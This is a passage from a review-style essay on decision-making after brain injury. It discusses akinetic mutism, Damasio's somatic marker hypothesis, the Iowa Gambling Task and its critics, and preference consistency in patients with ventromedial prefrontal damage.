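Interests can survive as well. *Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a man who became mute and motionless after bleeding around the brain. His old personality returned for short periods, several of which followed a seizure. During one of them he asked about the sale of his beloved fishing boat. He would not believe he had had a stroke, and after a night's sleep he was mute again. His attachment to the boat had evidently survived the mutism, even if he felt nothing about it while he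 was mute.

Other patients seem to have had thoughts but no wish to act on them. Mr. M knew he was drowning but later told his family that he "just didn't want to swim anymore". Seeing his daughter dive in got him moving. Palmisano and colleagues describe still other patients, with adynamia (a lack of drive after brain injury), who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do but can't get started. Clinicians may therefore be grouping together people who stop at different steps.

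The evidence on emotion is just as mixed. Laplane and Dubois reported that patients reacted appropriately to good and bad news but soon returned to neutral, whereas Scientific American calls them almost incapable of emotion. Habib suggested that patients could still feel some emotion even when their expression of it is blunted, which might explain part of the disagreement.

### Where the damage lies

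The wasp sting, the carbon monoxide and the small strokes damaged different structures but caused much the same inertia. Habib proposes that they all interrupted one loop, which runs from the anterior cingulate to the ventral striatum, then to the lower globus pallidus and the thalamus, and back to the cingulate. Damage at any point should have a similar effect if it interrupts the loop on both sides of the brain. Consistent with this, one of his patients did not develop the syndrome after a stroke in the right caudate nucleus, but did years later, after a second stroke in the white matter of the left frontal lobe.

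Larger sets of cases fit this pattern less well. According to Arnts and colleagues, Bhatia and Marsden's review of published cases, *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man* (1994), found abulia after 18 of 64 caudate lesions, and 15 of the 18 were on one side only. Habib suspects that inertia after one-sided damage is usually temporary. The review also found abulia in only 10 per cent of people with damage to the lentiform nuclei, where Laplane's patients had theirs.

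Damage to the anterior cingulate, particularly on both sides, is the main suspected cause of akinetic mutism. Yet surgeons have cut into this region on both sides as a treatment without causing the condition. The condition can also occur without lasting cingulate damage. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two people who became akinetic and mute after an artery burst, recovered rapidly, and had no visible stroke damage in the region. Swelling and pressure may have temporarily stopped it from working.

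In 2018, Darby and colleagues used lesion network mapping to identify the regions that each patient's lesion site is normally connected to. Arnts and colleagues report that all the patients with akinetic mutism had damage to a single network, defined by its connections to the anterior cingulate. This could explain how the cingulate can lose its influence on behaviour even when it is undamaged. It doesn't explain why the surgical patients kept speaking and moving, unless the operations left enough of the region working. The recent criticism of lesion network mapping also applies to this result.

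### Dopamine drugs

Strokes in the midbrain, whose dopamine cells supply much of this loop, can cause akinetic mutism. In animals, blocking the dopamine pathways disrupts eating, drinking and movement. Apomorphine, a drug that imitates dopamine, can reverse these effects.

The evidence in people is much weaker. Palmisano and colleagues call the reports of benefit after brain injury anecdotal and see a need for better trials. LD's doctors raised his dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, to 750 milligrams a day and saw no change. But Adam and colleagues' patient, who had damage to the globus pallidus, did respond to dopamine treatment. Two cases are too few to show how often the drugs work. LD also recovered later without levodopa. If he had been taking a drug at the time, his doctors would probably have credited it with the recovery, which is why a trial needs an untreated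 group.

### Did anyone test what they knew?

Much of the evidence that these patients still understand the consequences of their actions comes from tests of general intelligence and memory, which they can pass if the examiner keeps urging them on. Neither Habib nor Riveros and colleagues report anything like the five tests that Saver gave EVR. The businessman's bridge playing is better evidence in one respect, because a good player has to predict what others will do, but bridge is a game with fixed rules. Arnts and colleagues warn that even the usual screening tests are often of limited value in akinetic mutism, because the patients can't speak or move enough to take them.

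Scientific American's claim that patients cannot comprehend the consequences of their inaction is not based on a reported test either. Laplane and Dubois wrote that typical patients had "no projections for the future", but a person who does not think about the future unprompted may still be able to predict it when asked.

An examiner on the beach could have separated these possibilities by asking the young woman what would happen if she stayed in the sun for another hour. A wrong answer would point to a fault in her world model. If she answered correctly, the examiner could ask whether she had already thought about burning. If she had, and had stayed where she was, the failure would be in valuing the outcome or starting an action. If she hadn't, she would have had the knowledge but not used it to predict a burn, so she would have had no prediction to evaluate.

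## Do bodily feelings turn knowledge into choice?

Damasio attributed EVR's bad decisions to his missing feelings, partly because the standard tests had found little else wrong. Damasio still needed to explain how feelings help healthy people choose, and he needed an experiment that people without those feelings would fail.

### From an imagined outcome to a feeling

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, set out the account, which takes its name from the Greek word for body. Imagine a woman who once lost money by going into business with a charming colleague and who now receives a similar offer. On Damasio's theory, her brain goes through roughly these steps:

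1. The offer brings back relevant facts as mental images. She pictures the answers she could give and what each might lead to, next month and in ten years.
2. At almost the same moment, her vmPFC reactivates a link between this kind of situation and the emotion that went with it last time. The vmPFC stores only the link. Other parts of the cortex hold the facts, and structures such as the amygdala produce the emotion afresh.
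3. Her stomach tightens and her palms sweat, and the brain regions that sense the body register the change. Damasio calls this the body loop. There is also a shortcut, the "as if" loop, in which the brain puts those sensing regions directly into the state that the body would have caused, while the body itself does nothing.
4. The bodily feeling, real or simulated, occurs together with the image of the failed business and marks that outcome as bad. This is the somatic marker.
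5. If she notices the feeling, it works as an alarm. If she doesn't, it can still bias her choice, perhaps through dopamine.
6. She quickly drops the worst options and reasons about the few that are left.

Markers therefore assist reasoning rather than replace it. In the formula for expected value, the recalled facts supply P, the probability of each outcome. Damasio proposes that the marker supplies U, the outcome's worth to the chooser, while the person is still deliberating.

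Without markers, Damasio wrote, options and outcomes become "virtually equalized". The person has to work through a great many combinations by logic alone, which is slow and ignores much of their past experience. This seems to fit EVR's indecision over restaurants. Damasio added that random and impulsive choices were "a related pattern", which would also cover EVR's disastrous partnership. Because the theory allows for both indecision and rashness, it is hard to refute by observing how patients live, so the laboratory evidence matters more than usual.

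His group first measured *skin conductance responses*, small changes in sweating that indicate bodily arousal, in healthy people, people with damage outside the frontal lobes and people with vmPFC damage on both sides. All three groups responded normally to loud noises. Pictures of mutilated bodies and disasters produced responses in the first two groups but not in the vmPFC patients. This fits the second step, because a photograph of a disaster is alarming only through a learned link, while a loud noise is alarming without one, but the experiment did not require anyone to make a choice.

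### Four decks of cards

The Iowa group invented a card game for that purpose, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) gave each player a loan of $2,000 in play money and four identical-looking decks of cards. The player turned over one card at a time from any deck, trying to make as much money as possible. The player won money on every card, but some cards also carried a penalty. The game stopped after 100 cards, but the players did not know that in advance.

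| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of about $50 | $250 | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 | Gains $250 |

A card from A or B therefore costs the player $25 on average, and a card from C or D earns $25. The difference is hard to see at first because the bad decks start well. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card. After four cards, deck A has paid a net $250 and deck C $150. Deck A shows no net loss until its tenth card. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, and the $1,250 penalty comes on the ninth.

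Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with EVR and six similar patients. The healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. EVR also tried all the decks, but he and the other patients kept going back to A and B. Damasio reports that the patients lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, although several had poor memories. EVR retook the test after a month, 24 hours after that, and again six months later. He never improved, whereas healthy people who retook it did.

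The Iowa group had selected the seven patients because they already made bad decisions in daily life. Their results therefore show that the game can detect the problem in people who have it, but not how many people with vmPFC damage would fail.

### Do the patients ignore the future?

Bechara and colleagues considered three explanations in 1994. The patients might find the $100 wins unusually attractive, might not mind penalties, or might ignore future consequences. To separate these, the researchers reversed the game so that every card carried a penalty and only some carried rewards. Patients who craved rewards or did not mind penalties should have chosen the decks with large penalties and even larger rewards, which were now the profitable ones. Instead, the immediate penalties seemed to put them off. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients had a "myopia" for the future and were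 guided by immediate outcomes.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out a difficulty with this conclusion in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004). They observe that nothing in the game is delayed. A card from deck B may bring a $1,250 penalty, but the penalty comes immediately. A player who cared only about the next card, and had a fair idea of what each deck's cards were worth, would choose C or D. The patients' short-sightedness, if that is the right word, must lie in how they use past outcomes to judge the next card.

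By 1994 there were already two possible explanations for the patients' poor choices. Their working memory might be weak, which Damasio had mentioned as a possible cause of EVR's trouble, or they might keep future outcomes in mind without attaching any positive or negative value to them. Bechara and colleagues favoured the second explanation, or a mixture of the two, because of what they had begun to see in the players' skin responses.

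### Sweating before a bad card

In a study published in 1996, the Iowa group recorded skin conductance throughout the game. Damasio reports that healthy players began to sweat more in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and that this response grew as the game went on. They showed no comparable response before taking a card from a good deck. The vmPFC patients sweated normally when they lost money, but not before they took a card.

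The patients' sweat glands worked and they still registered a loss, so the fault lay specifically in reacting to a loss that had not yet happened. Damasio took the sweating to be a sign of the marker, an early warning that biased players against a deck. He also acknowledged another reading, in which players first work out that a deck is bad and then sweat because they know it. On that reading, the sweating results from the evaluation and does not influence the choice.

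The sweating response may not track how bad a deck is. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable payoffs. Maia and McClelland describe a later version by Tomb and colleagues (2002) in which the good decks varied most. Players sweated more before taking a card from the good decks, and they kept choosing them. Bechara and the Damasios replied that the sweating might have reflected a negative marker in the original game and a positive one in the later version.

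That is possible, since people sweat from excitement as well as dread. But because sweating rises in both cases, a player couldn't use it alone to decide whether to take the card. Some other bodily signal would have to distinguish the two, and Maia and McClelland noted that the Iowa group had not produced one. The simpler reading is that sweating reflects how much is at stake on the next card.

### Did players choose well before they knew why?

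The best-known claim about the game came a year later, in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997). The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. They used the answers to divide the game into periods. Players had no idea what was going on until about card 50, when they began to have a hunch that A and B were risky. By about card 80, many could explain why. Yet players seemed to sweat before choosing from the bad decks, and to start avoiding them, while they still said they knew nothing.

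The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997) reported the result as evidence for the value of hunches, and added that seven of the ten healthy players eventually understood the game. The other three chose well without ever understanding it.

Maia and McClelland suspected that the questions were the problem. If someone asks "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", a player may leave out anything that still feels like a guess. So they had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 with much more specific ones. The second group had to rate every deck, name the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimate each deck's average result. They also estimated its usual win, how many cards in ten brought a loss, and how large the average loss was. From those last three answers the researchers could work out what each player ought to expect:

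expected result per card = usual win − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who said that deck B paid $100 on every card and lost $1,250 on about one card in ten would score 100 − (1/10 × 1,250) = −25, which is correct.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. They did this because A and B are ahead early on, so a player who prefers them at card 15 is making sensible use of the evidence.

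The old questions produced much the same pattern as the Iowa group had found, including good choices by players who had only a hunch. With the new questions, most players could identify one of the best decks every time they were asked, starting at card 20. Players tended to show this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give numerical estimates that justified the choice. On three occasions one woman's estimates did not justify hers, but the reasons she had given in words did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they played, so there was no clear sign that the longer questionnaire had taught players to think harder about the decks.

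Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, answered that this left the theory intact. They argued that the theory requires an emotional signal, whether or not the player is conscious of it and however much the player knows about the decks. They added that the theory came from patients with damaged emotions and did not depend on the card game. They also maintained that the sweating began too early for conscious knowledge to have caused it.

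Maia and McClelland (2005) reanalysed their data to find when players knew that C and D, specifically, were the good decks. By card 50, at least 80 per cent knew this on every measure. In the 1997 experiment, neither the difference in sweating between good and bad decks nor the early preference for the good decks was statistically significant before the hunch period, which began at about card 50. According to the passage that The Seattle Times quoted from the original paper, all the healthy players had both hunches and sweating by that point, so the passage doesn't establish which came first.

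This game therefore gives little support to the claim that bodily signals come before conscious knowledge, though the claim could still be true. Maia and McClelland had no skin recordings of their own, so they could not test which came first in the same players. They also accepted that players might produce their estimates only when asked, while something else guides their choices. They suggested giving players a second task to occupy working memory, which should disrupt conscious strategies more than unconscious ones. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025) still presents the theory as claiming that emotion comes before explicit knowledge and contributes to it. The dispute over the 1997 experiment bears directly on that version of the theory, but much less on the version that Bechara and colleagues defended in 2005.

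### Does the body have to take part?

If bodily feelings guide choice, people whose brains receive few signals from the body should play badly. Two conditions reduce these signals. A high spinal cord injury blocks much of the signalling between body and brain. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure degenerate, so an emotion produces few of its usual bodily changes.

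North and O'Carroll tested people with spinal injuries in 2001, and Heims and colleagues tested people with pure autonomic failure in 2004. Neither group did worse on the gambling task than healthy people.

Defenders of the theory can point out that these conditions spare some routes between brain and body. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord, hormones travel in the blood, and the face can still move. More importantly, both groups have an intact brain, so the "as if" loop could simulate the missing bodily signals. Damasio had already suggested in 1996 that people may use the loop through the body less often than the simulated one.

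The reply is fair, but it weakens the evidence from skin conductance, which measures a bodily response. If the brain can generate a marker without involving the body, someone could have intact markers without sweating, and the patients' missing responses would no longer show that their markers were missing. The theory relies on the body loop to explain why sweating is evidence and on the "as if" loop to explain why losing the body's feedback does so little harm. Both loops could exist, but it is then difficult to think of a result with the card game that would count against the theory.

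Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who studies reward, questioned why the brain would send a signal out to the body and read it back when the vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, which helps to select actions. Maia and McClelland report his argument that the bodily route would be noisy and inefficient by comparison. They also cite experiments in which damage to one part of the amygdala disrupted automatic bodily reactions, and damage to another part disrupted learned actions. If the vmPFC is organised in a similar way, one large lesion could stop a patient from sweating and from choosing well, even though neither problem causes the other.

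That would answer a question Bechara and colleagues put to their critics: if conscious knowledge makes healthy players sweat, why don't patients who know which decks are bad sweat too? Perhaps the injury has broken two connections, one from knowledge to the sweat glands and one from knowledge to action. The missing skin response and the bad choices would then be two symptoms of the same damage.

### The reordered decks

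Decks A and B are tempting at the start because of their early payoffs. In a study published in 2005, Fellows and Martha Farah tested whether vmPFC patients could tell good decks from bad but couldn't get over a good first impression. They changed the order of the cards within each deck so that A and B no longer began with an advantage, and kept the decks otherwise the same. According to Maia and McClelland, the patients played this version about as well as healthy people.

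The somatic-marker hypothesis does not easily explain this result. Reordering the cards makes the game no less uncertain and the sums no easier. If patients fail the original version because nothing marks the bad decks as bad, they should fail the reordered version too. Yet they evidently could learn which decks to prefer from a mixture of gains and losses, provided they didn't first have to unlearn the opposite preference. This argument assumes that the patients also lacked markers in the reordered version.

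Several other studies have found that people with vmPFC damage are poor at *reversal learning*, which is learning that something good has turned bad, or the reverse. Bechara and colleagues did not dispute that some patients have this problem. They argued that a person needs a signal to stop doing what used to be rewarded, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also pointed out that many of their patients, like EVR, do very well at the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule keeps changing.

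Maia and McClelland thought the sorting test was a poor comparison. It asks a person to switch from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape, and this switching depends more on the sides of the frontal lobes. In reversal learning the features stay the same and only the payoffs swap. They conceded that markers might play a limited part in reversal learning. But damage to the areas of the striatum that receive signals from the vmPFC also impairs reversal learning, which suggests to them that the direct route is enough.

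One finding doesn't fit neatly with either side. The patients do leave a bad deck after a large loss, much as healthy players do, but they come back to it sooner and more often. According to Bechara and colleagues, Julie Stout fitted a mathematical model to patients' choices and found that they depended more on the latest outcome than on the whole run of past ones. A player like that has no trouble reversing, and leaves the deck after a loss but returns once the memory of it has faded. But the same player should also struggle with the reordered decks, where a rare large penalty is just as easy to forget. The two results may come from different patients, since the injuries vary so much, or the opening run of wins may affect later choices for longer than the model allows for.

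### When it pays not to feel a loss

Damasio did not claim that emotions always improve decisions. A 2005 study by Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Bechara and the Damasios, gave an example of emotions doing harm. In each round, players chose whether to keep a small sum or bet it on a coin toss. The bet favoured the player, so the best policy was to bet every time. Healthy players tended to become cautious after a loss, while patients with damage to regions involved in emotion, including the vmPFC, kept betting and finished with more money.

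The game rewards anyone who keeps investing, whether they understand the odds or just don't care about the money, so the results don't show that these patients evaluated the bets better. Indifference to losses helps when the odds are good but leads to heavy losses when they are bad. It might therefore explain both the good results with the coin and the bad ones with the cards.

Still, the study is useful evidence against the simple view that people without markers can't act or can't choose sensibly. The patients decided without difficulty and didn't get stuck going over the options the way EVR did with restaurants. The study also supports the more modest claim that emotion affects what people choose. Bechara and colleagues left open the question of when emotional signals help and when they get in the way. That is reasonable, but it weakens the theory's predictions, because a missing marker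 is now compatible with both good and bad results. To make a firm prediction, a researcher would have to say beforehand whether emotional signals help or get in the way in that particular game.

### How well does the card game measure anything?

Much of this argument rests on a single task with a mixed record. The patients do have difficulty with it, and Schneider and Koenigs cite recent studies that replicated this difficulty and others that found it stable over time. Retesting healthy people is less informative, because they improve with practice and a second score partly reflects what they remember from the first test.

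Healthy players also don't always behave as the theory predicts. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* (2008) lists a growing number of studies in which they prefer deck B, which has nine clear wins and one huge penalty in every ten cards. Bechara was on the team for one of those studies. Many people seem to attend more to how often a deck loses than to how much it loses overall, so it is risky to infer a missing marker from a preference for deck B. The usual score, which adds A and B together and compares them with C and D, can also hide which kind of mistake a player is making.

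The task is not specific to the vmPFC either. The nine comparison patients of 1994 played normally, even though some had damage to the upper side of the frontal lobe. Several later studies, however, found poor play after damage there. Bechara and colleagues accepted this finding and attributed it to weak working memory and similar problems. The best evidence that the vmPFC still has a special role comes from Gläscher and colleagues (2012), who mapped the injuries of 344 patients. Schneider and Koenigs report that, in that study, poor play was most strongly associated with vmPFC damage, while poor scores on tests of planning and mental control were associated with damage to the side of the frontal lobe and the anterior cingulate.

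Messimeris and colleagues consider the results hard to interpret in any case, because the game combines guaranteed wins, uncertain losses and an apparent reversal. A patient who has trouble with any one of these could fail.

Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence judged that the somatic-marker hypothesis needed more empirical support to remain tenable. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015) sets out similar criticisms and the defenders' reply that none of them is fatal and that other kinds of data support the theory. The criticisms remove most of the reasons for preferring Damasio's idea to a theory in which the vmPFC influences choice without relying on bodily signals, but they don't refute it.

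### Patients who knew and still chose badly

In the 1997 study, several of the vmPFC patients could say which decks were bad but kept choosing from them, and still did not sweat beforehand. This is the most important finding for the separation of knowledge from choice, though it has had less attention than the dispute over hunches. The Iowa group concluded that without emotional biases, knowledge "may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior". Maia and McClelland accepted the observation, which they called fascinating, but rejected the explanation.

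This is a stronger case than EVR's success with Saver's stories, because here the knowledge and the choice concern the same cards. Time pressure alone can't explain the patients' failure, because players can take as long as they like. But there were only a few of these patients, and they had answered the old, open-ended questions. Maia and McClelland gave their detailed questionnaire to students, not patients. Someone who calls deck B bad may still underestimate how bad it is, in which case the mistake would be partly in the forecast.

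If the patients understood the decks as well as they seemed to, avoiding a losing deck takes some step beyond knowing that it loses money, and vmPFC damage can disrupt that step. In Damasio's theory, the step is a bodily feeling. The evidence for this is weak, since people with little feedback from the body play normally and sweating doesn't distinguish a good prospect from a bad one. A direct signal from the vmPFC to the striatum would serve equally well as that step.

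These patients could still evaluate outcomes to some extent. They sweated when they lost money, avoided a deck for a while after a large penalty, and apparently learned to prefer the good decks when the cards came in a different order. Losses mattered to them once they had happened, but when choosing the next card, they seem to have given too little weight to losses they could predict from a deck that had once paid well.

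## Does ventromedial damage remove values or part of the model of the world?

Patients can fail the card game for several reasons, but a preference test is much simpler. An experimenter shows someone two chocolate bars or two puppies and asks which they prefer. The person can see both options and has nothing to predict, so if people with vmPFC damage still choose oddly, a faulty world model is an unlikely cause.

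### Choosing between things in plain view

Nobody can be wrong about which puppy they prefer, so researchers look for answers that contradict each other. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should also prefer apples to plums. Such preferences are *transitive*. If the person picks plums over apples, the three choices form a cycle, and a trader could keep charging them a small fee to swap each fruit for the one they prefer to it.

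Fellows and Farah reported in 2007 that people with vmPFC damage made more of these cycles than others when choosing between foods, colours or famous people. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the test with larger sets of 12 items each (fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies). They showed every possible pair within each set to 15 people with vmPFC damage, eight with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people. Everyone also made visual judgments, such as which of two lines was longer. The vmPFC group had more erratic preferences than the other two groups but did not differ significantly on the visual judgments, so poor eyesight or inattention can't explain the result.

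Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used a stricter test from economics, with real snacks. Suppose a person picks bundle B when bundle A is also on offer, and later picks A over a bundle that contains everything in B and more. If the person prefers more food to less, no fixed set of values could produce both choices. The vmPFC patients were more likely to make such inconsistent choices. Seven of them also took part in Henri-Bhargava and colleagues' study, so the two studies' findings are not fully independent.

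*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) distinguishes two ways a cycle can arise. A person might reliably pick plums over apples, which would mean that they weren't choosing by value at all. Or they might have an ordinary ranking that shifts from moment to moment, with plums briefly ranked above apples when that pair comes up. They would then be choosing by value, but their values would be unstable.

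To find out which it was, Yu and colleagues had people make the same choices again and again. The participants were 13 people with vmPFC damage, ten with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. They chose between five artworks, five brands of chocolate and five gambles, and saw each pair 15 times. If every choice follows some ordinary ranking, even a shifting one, then any three options must satisfy this rule:

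P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Someone who chose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C only 10 per cent would score 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 and break the rule. None of the vmPFC patients significantly broke it in any category, across 39 tests. Healthy people broke it in five of 60 tests.

Passing is less impressive than it sounds, because a person who tossed a coin for every choice would score only 0.5. But the patients weren't choosing at random. One of the four who made unusually many cycles still picked a favourite artwork over each of the others at least 93 per cent of the time. In a model fitted to everyone's choices and decision times, differences in ranking influenced the vmPFC patients about as strongly as they influenced other people, but the patients' decisions were noisier.

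The patients therefore still had values and used them, but less consistently. Yu and colleagues suggest that other regions, such as the ventral striatum, can sustain value-based choice after vmPFC damage. They also mention that the vmPFC may help healthy people remember their earlier choices, which could explain part of their consistency without involving valuation. The researchers tried to limit the role of memory by spacing out the repeated pairs.

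The inconsistency may not be specific to the vmPFC either. In a separate set of choices, Yu and colleagues found cycles in about 10 per cent of choices by vmPFC patients, 9 per cent by people with other frontal damage and 6 per cent by healthy people. However, only the vmPFC group showed the extra noise in the fitted model.

### How much slower do flat values make a decision?

If EVR couldn't choose a restaurant because they all seemed about equally good to him, patients with vmPFC damage should also be slow to choose between puppies. But Henri-Bhargava and colleagues found that these patients took about as long as healthy people, and both groups were slower when they liked two options almost equally. However, the instructions told everyone to choose as quickly as they could without choosing at random, which may have hurried people who would otherwise have taken longer.

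A standard model of choice shows how much slowing to expect. In an *evidence accumulation* model, a running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed *v*, which reflects the difference in value between the two options. Random noise also pushes the total up and down. The person chooses the better option when the total reaches an upper boundary, +*a*, or the worse one if it reaches −*a* first. With the noise set to 1, the averages are:

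mean decision time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*a* × *v*)

chance of choosing the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × *a* × *v*))

The function tanh is almost equal to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 when the input is large.

| Value signal *v* | Boundaries | Mean decision time | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| 0.1 | ±1 | 1.00 | 55% |
| 0.1 | ±3.5 | 11.8 | 67% |

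Cutting the value signal from 2 to 0.1 only about doubles the decision time, but it makes the choice little better than chance. Noise alone will soon carry the total to one boundary or the other, so the mean time is 1.00 even with no value signal.

Suppose a healthy diner takes five minutes to choose between two restaurants. With hardly any value signal, the same diner would take about ten minutes and would often choose the worse one. EVR could take two hours or more. To reproduce that delay, the model also needs boundaries about three and a half times as far out, as in the last row of the table. If he never decided, he may have had no working boundary at all. Flat values therefore explain erratic choices well, but explaining hours of indecision also requires boundaries that are farther out or missing.

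EVR may have kept going because he didn't mind losing the evening, in which case the stopping rule would depend on evaluation. Or he may have misjudged how much more he would learn by driving to another restaurant, which would be a mistake in his world model.

Yu and colleagues' patients, who could take as long as they liked, showed no sign of a raised boundary. When they picked the option they usually ranked lower, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for healthy people. In the fitted model, this difference came from noise about a third higher than in healthy people. However, Yu and colleagues had to fix one quantity to estimate the others, and they gave everyone the same boundary. Lowering both the boundary and the value signal by a quarter, instead of raising the noise, would have produced the same choices and times. So the patients may have had noisier values, or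 they may have settled for less evidence from a weaker signal, and neither would make them slower.

Other parts of decision-making also seem to survive vmPFC damage. People tend to choose whatever they look at for longer, perhaps because evidence for an option builds up while they look at it. In *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, Vaidya and Fellows (2015) found that vmPFC damage did not change this tendency, while damage higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobe exaggerated it.

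Choosing a restaurant is also more complicated than choosing a puppy, because the diner has to combine the menu, the seating and the atmosphere, and can always find out more. Vaidya and Fellows (2020) argue in *Under construction* that the vmPFC and neighbouring regions matter most for such complex values. According to Messimeris and colleagues, vmPFC patients weighed the qualities of artworks unusually in one study but weighed the features of houses normally in another. Messimeris and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that patients have particular trouble when an option's worth depends on how its features combine. For example, good food and a quiet room might each be pleasant, but be worth far more together on an anniversary.

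Patients may also find it harder to stick with a decision. Healthy people tend to persist with a goal even when switching would be better. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* reports that, among 23 people with damage in various parts of the brain, those with vmPFC damage showed less of this tendency. That helps in a game that rewards switching, but when choosing a restaurant it could mean reconsidering the choice whenever they learn something new.

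### MJ, who couldn't choose from a menu but won at betting

MJ, a 59-year-old man, had problems similar to EVR's. Twenty-nine years earlier, someone attacked him from behind and he fell on some railings, which damaged his vmPFC on both sides. He went back to work and kept his job, but he hugged strangers and sometimes lost his temper over very little. He could spend more than half an hour choosing from a menu. His mood and motivation were normal.

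Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, gave MJ a gambling game. In each of 160 rounds, he chose a red or a blue square and then bet between £1 and £20 that it would win. Each colour had either a 70 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of winning, and the chances changed every 8 or 16 rounds. Sometimes both colours were good and sometimes both were bad, so to bet well he had to judge how likely his colour was to win, as well as which colour was better. On average, a £20 bet gains £8 at a 70 per cent chance (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20) and loses £8 at a 30 per cent chance.

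MJ won £114, more than anyone else. The 33 healthy players won £13.97 on average, and 16 people with damage on one side of the medial frontal lobe won £8.24. MJ won 57 per cent of his rounds, compared with 52 per cent for healthy players, and did not choose significantly better colours. But he placed his large bets when his colour was likely to win. Healthy players tended to repeat the size of their last bet whatever the odds, and MJ did this less.

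He could hardly have played like this without tracking the odds and caring about the money. Manohar and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC normally brings recent context into a decision, which may be useful in ordinary life but was a drawback in this game, where the last bet did not affect the next. His success also supports the idea that indecision over a menu need not come from weak values, because the same man valued his bets well when he had few options.

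MJ is only one patient, and he had almost three decades to adapt. A violent injury can also cause damage that a scan doesn't show. Unlike many people with vmPFC damage, MJ played the Iowa Gambling Task normally. The patients with one-sided damage showed only part of the effect. Like MJ, they relied less on their previous bets, but they didn't place their large bets any better than healthy people did.

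### Missing knowledge

Patients may also choose badly because they have lost part of their world model. EVR passed Saver's tests, but *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* found gaps in a group of 20 patients with vmPFC damage, most of them veterans wounded in Vietnam. On a 37-question test of social understanding, healthy people averaged 24.6, patients with damage on one side 20.6, and patients with damage on both sides 17.8. Guessing every answer would give a score of about 11.

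The patients had trouble matching drawings that showed the same feeling through a face, a gesture or a posture, and finding the missing picture in a cartoon story. They were not significantly worse than healthy people at choosing what would happen next in a cartoon, the test that EVR had passed. But that test had only ten questions per person, so it could easily have missed a modest problem. An earlier report described a woman with orbitofrontal damage who failed it.

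These difficulties could lead to bad forecasts even if the patients' ability to predict is intact. Someone who mistakes an angry colleague for an amused one may correctly predict how an amused person would respond to another joke, but be wrong about how this colleague will respond. EVR did not face this problem with Saver's stories, because they described each situation in words.

In other cases, patients seem to have the relevant knowledge but not to use it. *Altered communicative decisions following ventromedial prefrontal lesions* (2015) tested eight people with vmPFC damage, who had to communicate without words with two partners they believed were an adult and a child. One person secretly played both partners without knowing which one they were playing at any given time, so the two behaved alike. Healthy people and people with other brain damage adjusted how they communicated for the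 supposed child. The vmPFC patients communicated effectively and were motivated to do so, but they did not make this adjustment.

The patients' view of the future may be incomplete too. According to Schneider and Koenigs, vmPFC damage impairs the ability to think about the future and about what might have been. In 2005, Fellows and Farah reported that patients with this damage tended to look less far ahead than other people, but did not devalue delayed rewards unusually steeply. Messimeris and colleagues cite later studies that disagree about delayed rewards. In some, vmPFC patients were more impatient than other people, and in others they weren't.

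People who don't think far ahead can make the same choices as people who don't care about the future. Suppose that joining a business would give someone pleasure worth 5 this month, with a 40 per cent chance of a bankruptcy worth −50 in two years. The value of joining is 5 + (0.4 × −50) = −15, so they should refuse. A person who dreads bankruptcy as much as anyone, but thinks no further ahead than next month, will count only the 5 and accept. This could explain some of EVR's decisions. He mentioned plenty of consequences when Saver asked him to continue a story, but he may not have thought of them unprompted.

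### Knowledge of consequences in frontotemporal degeneration

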